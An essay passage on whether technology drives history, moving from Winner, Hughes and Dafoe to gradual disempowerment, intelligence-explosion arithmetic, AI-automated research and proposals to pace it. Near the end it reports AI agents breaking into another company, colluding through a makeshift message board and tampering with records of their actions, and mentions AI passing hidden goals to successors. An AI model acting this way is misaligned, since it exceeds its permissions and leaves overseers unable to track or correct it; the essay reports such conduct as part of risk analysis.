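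Mars Hill Audio explains that Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a researcher once asked Winner about his attitudes toward the gas company. He wasn't sure he had any, but he formed some while rating whether its employees were prompt and courteous. He did object to private ownership of utilities, but the form had no place for that. A company that relies on such forms will probably improve whatever the forms measure.

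Winner also writes about technological drift, in which many technologies, each developed for a narrow purpose, combine to produce results that nobody intended or chose. People live with the harms and rarely recognize where they came from.

This claim is easier to believe than Ellul's, since it requires only that people not pay attention. It is also harder to test. Winner mentions frozen meals replacing home cooking, but many people were glad to cook less. To show that technology changed their aims, rather than served aims they already had, we would need to know what they wanted beforehand and whether they would have accepted the exchange. Winner's later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* accepts that studying the social circumstances behind a technology is a useful antidote to naive determinism, but insists that the technology itself also matters.

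### Hughes: momentum grows with size

Hughes's technological momentum comes from the factories, trained staff, suppliers and laws that a system acquires as it grows, and from the many people who come to depend on it. A young system has few of these, so people can shape it fairly easily.

Hughes found an example in the German chemical industry. BASF had learned to make ammonia under very high pressure before the First World War. After the war, its engineers and equipment were underused, so it looked for other products and eventually made gasoline from coal, which cost more than gasoline from oil. In December 1933, IG Farben, the larger company that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price for the gasoline. The managers could have written off their investment, as companies often do, but it gave them a strong reason to sign.

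A large system can still change direction, though its momentum makes it harder to control. Hughes pointed to American carmakers, which turned to smaller and cleaner cars in the 1970s when oil prices, foreign competitors and new laws put pressure on them. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that results from momentum. While a technology is young and easy to change, people don't yet know what harm it will do, and once they know, changing it is expensive.

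### The constructivists' bicycle

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker denied that technology has a direction of its own. Their main example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men admired it as fast and daring, but many women and older men considered it dangerous. Because these groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, designers tried many forms, and the modern low bicycle took about two decades to prevail. Constructivists argue that technology appears autonomous only in hindsight, because people who know only the design that prevailed see the earlier models as steps toward it.

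The history of the bicycle's air-filled tire complicates this view. Its inventor wanted to reduce vibration, which did not bother racing cyclists, and people laughed at how the tire looked. Then cyclists using it began to win races. Racers who still disliked air tires could refuse them, but they would lose.

### Competitive selection

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, turned this kind of pressure into a general explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that military and economic competition can push societies along a path that nobody chose. His argument runs roughly as follows:

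1. Countries, armies and companies can adopt a new technology or refuse it.
2. Some technologies make those who adopt them much richer or stronger than those who refuse.
3. When rivalry is intense, the weaker side loses wars, territory or customers. It then copies the winner, submits or disappears.
4. No government or agreement can make all the rivals refuse together.
5. The technology therefore spreads, along with the laws and habits needed to use it, even if most people would have preferred to live without it.

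Selection can spread a technology even if nobody changes their mind about using it. Suppose 10 of 100 equally large companies adopt a machine and grow by 10 percent a year, while the others grow by 2 percent. After 30 years, the 10 adopters do more than half of all the business. If the machine had raised their growth to only 3 percent, their share would be 13 percent.

The mechanism should therefore work where rivalry is intense, the advantage is large and nobody can enforce an agreement. Elsewhere people have more freedom, which is why Dafoe thinks that determinists and constructivists can both be right. A study summarized by PoliSciData provides some evidence for the role of rivalry. It found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more of them, and that the change in power comes before the change in adoption. The study measured only the speed of adoption,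 so it doesn't show that countries adopted technologies they would rather have refused.

### Technologies that people restrained

Cases of restraint offer a better test, since Dafoe's mechanism should fail where its conditions are missing.

| Technology | Rivalry | Advantage from using it | Enforceable agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Commercial | Small, once substitutes existed | Yes | Production almost ended |
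| Supersonic airliners | Commercial, plus national prestige | Small or negative | None on building them | Service ended in 2003 |
| Supersonic fighters | Intense | Large | No | All major air forces adopted them |
| Biological weapons | Intense | Disputed | No | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union secretly expanded |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Little from 1615 to 1853 | Small in peacetime | Yes, under one dominant government | Japan kept its guns but hardly improved them |

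Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they later banned it almost entirely. The treaty restricts trade in CFCs with countries that stay outside it, so refusing to join brought little advantage, and companies such as DuPont had substitutes to sell. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and a study the next year traced much of it to eastern China. China took action against illegal producers, and the emissions fell. The case still partly supports Ellul, because many of the substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to reduce those too.

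People accepted or rejected supersonic flight depending on what they would lose by refusing it. In 1971 the U.S. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, partly because of its cost and noise. Britain and France built Concorde, but it burned so much fuel per passenger that only their two national airlines ever added it to their fleets. Airlines without it lost little. In the same decades, all the major air forces bought supersonic fighters, which used much the same technology, because a slower fighter was likely to be shot down. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on supersonic flight over land, so the restraint on civilian use may not last.

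Biological weapons fit the theory less well. President Richard Nixon gave them up in 1969, at the height of the Cold War, before any treaty required it. A 1972 treaty banned them but didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a program that employed tens of thousands of people. Dafoe's argument explains the Soviet cheating, but it explains American restraint only if the weapons offered little advantage to a country that already had nuclear ones. Nixon's advisers thought so, but American trials in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over very large areas.

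In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan, which had used many guns in the wars of the late sixteenth century, went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Historians have since shown that he exaggerated. Lords kept their arsenals, and villagers owned many guns, which they used against wild boar and deer. Mostly, the Japanese stopped improving guns and using them in battle. The Tokugawa shoguns had ended the civil wars and controlled gunmaking, and no foreign army threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, rivalry returned and Japan soon began importing modern weapons. This corrected history fits Dafoe's theory even better than Perrin's version does.

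Most of these cases support the theory's conditions and count against Ellul's claim that progress is irreversible, at least for a single technology. But once a technology has been restrained, it is easy to conclude that its advantage must have been small. Perrow's chart of dangerous systems had a similar weakness. A fair test would estimate the advantage before anyone knew the outcome, and by that standard biological weapons remain a problem for Dafoe.

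Believing that a technology is unstoppable can also help to make it so. For example, a government that expects every rival to adopt a weapon will not put much effort into a treaty against it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Dotson (2015) examines how such beliefs discourage democratic decisions about technology.

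### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied a version of competitive selection to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", whose outcomes hardly depend on which people or machines take part. If one participant drops out or tries to resist, others take over its role, as happens in overfishing.

In Critch's main story, a company sells software that can do a manager's job. Businesses that use it decide faster and win customers, so others adopt it. These businesses increasingly deal with partners that can keep up. Eventually a web of automated companies mines, builds and ships mostly for its own members. People still sit on the boards, and many shareholders are getting rich, so they have little reason to object. The companies give governments plausible explanations of how this helps the public. By the time people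 are certain that production is using up things they need to live, such as farmland, water and oxygen, they depend too much on the companies to shut them down.

No single machine in the story plans to harm anyone, and the early steps require little more than what companies already do. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes how a chief executive's job might shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead" because the AI's advice is repeatedly good and rivals are using similar advice. The later steps need more support. Companies that ruin farmland must either not care that their owners need food or be unable to stop, and competition alone does not establish either.

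### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of why nobody would stop. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they cannot neglect people entirely. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people will lose most of their power to steer them.

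In the United States, workers have long received about 60 percent of national income, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. The economy produces coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If people lose their wages and companies buy mostly from one another, the economy will produce what companies want instead. The change can begin before AI is able to replace workers, because people who expect a machine to take over a profession will stop training for it, which makes the machine more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this self-reinforcing loop "anticipatory disinvestment".

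The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed human hosts, so a belief that destroyed everyone who held it would die out. This limits how harmful beliefs can become, and AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another would remove the limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, the text entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then easily take on the same personality. The harm was slight, and this loop has so far been easy to break because companies now usually train or instruct their models to avoid the personality.

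States also depend on their citizens. Suppose harsh repression would cut people's output by a quarter. If their work makes up 60 percent of the economy, repression shrinks the economy by 15 percent, but if their work makes up 4 percent, it shrinks by only 1 percent. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future in which citizens contribute so little with "rentier states", which live on oil or other natural wealth and can afford to ignore their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a check that would disappear if machines replaced them.

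The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer decide much, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure food or energy. The argument for the relative form is considerably stronger, because absolute disempowerment would also require people to lose their property, their vote and every other means of getting a small share of a very rich economy.

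*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another mechanism, which operates inside institutions. Once machines make decisions quickly, human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck, and institutions remove it to save money. This can happen even in an agency with no competitors, since it still has a budget. The lack of competitors also makes it easier to prevent, because a legislature can tell the agency to pay for human review.

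### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative route, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse. A society weakened in this way resembles the computer service that ran normally until a brief fault pushed it into lasting overload.

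Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms together will be worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the total will be catastrophic. The second claim is plausible for some pairs of harms. For example, if disinformation has made people distrust doctors, an AI-assisted biological attack will probably kill more people.

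The claim that the combined effect will be catastrophic is much harder to support, and Bales argues only that it deserves study. He leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, because he wants to examine how things might go wrong. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it gives no estimate of how likely they are. Societies have also survived overlapping wars, depressions and epidemics.

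The two gradual theories imply different remedies. Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, so reserves and backups would help. Kulveit and colleagues describe one that may run very well without people, and making it more robust could make it harder to change.

### Owners, voters and aligned AI

The people who own companies might order them to change course. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labor will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. Competition also shifts wealth toward the owners who intervene least. Suppose two owners both earn 10 percent a year, and one spends half of that on houses and charity while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years the second owner is about ten times as rich as the first. But the second owner could still start spending at any time, so owners lose control altogether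 only if their companies stop obeying them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in the online discussion of Critch's essay. He argued that machines that really served their owners would not help to kill them, so the production web must involve machines that fail to do what people want. Critch worries that each machine may serve its own company well while nobody looks after the companies' combined effects. Kulveit and colleagues agree with Critch that society can drift even while every AI system follows its instructions.

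An honest AI adviser would warn a fishing captain that the fish are disappearing, but it would also have to say that staying in port won't save the fish if the other boats go out. Aligned AI therefore keeps each captain informed without giving the captains collective control over the fishing, although it might help them negotiate and check one another's catches.

Helping one person can also harm another directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant that shared a space with its user and a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly, the bystander lost power in 96 percent of the simulated settings if the assistant inferred and pursued the user's goal, but in only 27 percent if it tried to maximize the user's own power to act. The simulation doesn't show what would happen if the bystander had an assistant too, which is the situation optimists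 have in mind.

People may also change what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, looks for signs that users are forming distorted views of reality, making judgments that are not authentically theirs or acting against their own values. It does not count deference as harmful in itself, since following good advice can serve a person's goals. This connects to Kulveit and colleagues because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well. That would be a measurable form of Winner's reverse adaptation.

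Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state, since citizens who live on government payments have less leverage over the government. Their comparison with oil states is weaker evidence than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists dispute this. If the order of events matters, democracies that decide how to share AI income while workers still have leverage will be much better placed than those that wait.

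### Resistance as negative feedback

In the most sustained criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) calls the gradual theories technologically deterministic and argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. New technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. AI also threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology itself does, and calls this a "social singularity".

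The charge is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest, regulation and checks between institutions at some length. They argue that these corrections can weaken or backfire. A company can spend its profits from AI on lobbying and advertising, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests early. The dispute is about the relative strength of amplifying and counteracting loops, which in Maruyama's account decides what happens when both run together, but neither side has measured it.

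Historical evidence doesn't settle the matter in Jedlička's favor either. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines remained in use. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. But the writers won a contract that restricts how studios may use AI. They were few enough to act together, and the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will no longer be needed in this way, so their theory implies that resistance will work better early than late.

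Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of power less likely. If Dafoe is right, such differences can last when caution puts a country at only a moderate disadvantage, as going without Concorde did, but not when it leaves the country defenseless.

AI seems to meet Dafoe's conditions fairly well. Companies and governments compete hard, many expect a large advantage, and no enforceable agreement limits AI in general. But the advantage of using AI is different from the advantage of using it without human supervision. A bank that refuses AI altogether may lose its customers, whereas a bank that has a person approve large loans may lose only a little time. Competition forces people out only where keeping them involved is a large disadvantage. Within one country, a law can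 place that disadvantage on every competitor equally, as safety rules already do, but no government can do this for rival armies.

A slow process also leaves time to respond, if people can see it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that even in military systems, people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labor's share of income, AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments already publish figures for labor's share, but to count the decisions, they would have to make companies disclose which ones AI systems made.

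## AI that speeds up AI research

Competition can push companies to build better AI even if the AI does none of the research. But AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If each generation makes the next one arrive sooner, AI could improve faster than people can respond.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile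 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Research usually gets harder as it advances, because people make the easy discoveries first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress in computer chips, farming and medicine has required more and more researchers. Good's machines would set off an intelligence explosion only if they got better at research faster than the research got harder.

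### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Suppose AI systems do all the research, using a fixed number of computer chips. Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

For quality to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

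2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but with twice as many researchers it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software has recently been doubling the efficiency of AI training at roughly that rate.

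| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 111 months | No limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 45 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 28 months | 41 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 15 months | 16 months |

The model can't be right about the last column, because nothing doubles infinitely often in 41 months. Chips can only run so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1. But growth could still be worryingly fast after that. With r at 0.8, as in the first row, ten doublings would make software about 1,000 times as efficient in only a little over nine years.

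### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who wrote about them in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a slowdown.

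Known errors bias these estimates in both directions. Companies were buying far more chips during the years the estimates cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from those chips, in which case r is too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which is a rough measure because companies in the field keep much of their work secret.

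Using averages from the three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their equation also includes a number for the benefit of adding researchers at the same time, which averages 1.4. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate one another's work. If the number is 0.7 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 32 months. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace of acceleration also depends on this much less certain number.

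### Chips, experiments and training time

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organization Forethought, argued that AI software could improve explosively even without more chips. They acknowledged that experiments are expensive and that training a model takes months, but thought researchers could find ways around both problems. They also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, as did employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

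Companies would have no shortage of AI systems to do research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. But these systems would also need chips for their experiments, and a million of them waiting for the same chips may achieve little more than a thousand would.

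Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found an explosion driven by software alone to be impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but other methods work well only at large scale. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question.

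Training time could also set a minimum length for each generation. If every doubling required a new three-month training run and r were 1.2, training would limit the pace from the fifth doubling on. Progress would then be fast but would no longer accelerate. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 80 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be five times as fast. Better AI could not make it any faster until AI took over some of the remaining work.

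### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

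These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company benefits from a reputation for having powerful AI. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in the same article, expects AI to keep progressing and sees no particular cause for concern.

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, a model must speed up a small AI training program. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

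The evidence that AI can choose a good direction for research is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so the result doesn't mean that the model has better judgment overall.

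### TasteVal: testing judgment separately from coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the judgment of AI models and human experts more directly. Each model or expert could design experiments and interpret the results but could not write code. A separate AI, the same for all participants, carried out the experiments. This comparison matters for the dispute over chips because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

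The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard for the models.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the chip time to get equally good results. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

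If chip time is ignored, the leading models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores usually rise slowly toward the end of an attempt, so a researcher who is only slightly better can reach the experts' final score much sooner. The three-month figure is more relevant if chips are scarce, and the 14.6-month figure if the goal is the best possible result.

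Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this result is no evidence that the models were less inventive than the experts. It suggests that both could do well without a new idea.

Real research is also messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, and the test did not cover choosing which problem to work on. If AI improves more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, people may continue to set the pace of research.

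### Is progress accelerating?

Faster research leads to an explosion only if each improvement in AI shortens the time to the next one. If AI makes research twice as fast and then stops getting better at it, software that doubled every 4.5 months will double every 2.25 months and keep that pace.

The best outside evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.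 METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI abilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI was still writing very little of Anthropic's code. The change coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

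It is also unclear how much progress speeds up when people work faster. Anthropic had estimated that overall progress would double only if employees' productivity gain were about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if people worked about five times as fast. METR's later finding fits that guess better, unless employees became vastly more productive in the meantime.

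On this evidence, AI is speeding up research at one leading company, perhaps by a lot. A single doubling of the pace cannot show whether r is above or below 1, because in the model AI does all the research, while in reality people still do much of it. A better test would be whether each new generation of AI models speeds up research by more than the last one did.

### Who could stop it?

A training run takes months, and engineers can cancel it at any time, but as with Wiener's bottle factory, they may not know that they should. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it, which gives the company a reason to review less. Chan and colleagues worry that an AI system with harmful goals could secretly pass them on to its successors. They also describe the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company.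 About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Operators who depend on such records could lose control without noticing.

Companies and governments can stop the process where they control it. In June 2026 the U.S. government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). That restricted sales, but AI can speed up research inside a company without being sold.

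Companies also mostly measure their own acceleration. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document called it plausible that the company had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, and adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

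Governments would have to act quickly if progress did accelerate. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, software improves about 40-fold in two years at a constant growth rate, but about 190-fold if r is 1.2. A government that took two years to respond would therefore be preparing for the wrong situation, even if it had measured the original growth rate correctly.

Collective control is the weakest. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed publicly within a day, Parekh reports, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already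 spoken against the idea. Agreeing in public is easy, though, and none of these companies can be sure that the others will slow down.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can improve the whole industry by setting a good example. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies often then take an interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, whereas slowing down requires a great deal.

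In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival could lose half its lead in that time.

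The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use any better methods it finds once training begins. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate doesn't count possible gains from better security and alignment during those six weeks, which were the reasons Anthropic gave for the delay.

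The decision shows that one company can delay its most important project without a law or an accident forcing it to. This is good evidence that an institution can control its own work, but not that anyone can control the pace of AI as a whole.

### Waiting periods

Amodei also wants a law to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors, and those build theirs, without human involvement or understanding. Under his proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait.

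Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI [artificial superintelligence] by only 126 days*. The table compares their results with Lifland's, which are not an independent check because they come from the same group's modeling.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
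| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research | Lifland |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. Delayed neutrons are a better comparison, because the wait lengthens each generation without reducing how much it adds to the next. Delayed neutrons cannot slow a reaction that prompt neutrons can sustain alone, and a waiting period similarly does little if researchers can make nearly the same progress with the models they already have. Gould and Bostock give this as the reason for the short delays.

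Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, mocks the 14-day wait for each generation of models. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's proposal was like slowing down to 50. After Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations were enough to reach a dangerous level, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

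### Ban, pause or slow down

A ban on self-improvement would be hard to define. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years for routine work such as filtering data and making calculations on their chips more efficient. A ban on all such help would outlaw many ordinary programming tools. A ban on only fully automated research would be easy to evade, because a company could have someone approve each step without understanding it. A company might also evade the waiting period, which would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, by making many small improvements instead of one large one. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the waiting period would apply to every improvement.

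The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Inspectors could find large data centers fairly easily, but companies can use the same chips to run experiments or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also have to check how the chips were being used. Chan and colleagues recommend developing such checks, and ways to pause particular research in a data center, before an agreement exists. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except the one it favors.

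Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues it would delay cures and other benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

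Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The two sides disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which would make an agreement with China necessary. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes much less about international coordination, but his figures also suggest a need for it. He argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese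 ones. Unless export controls on chips lengthen that lead, the United States could not gain even the time Amodei asks for without falling behind or persuading China to slow down too.
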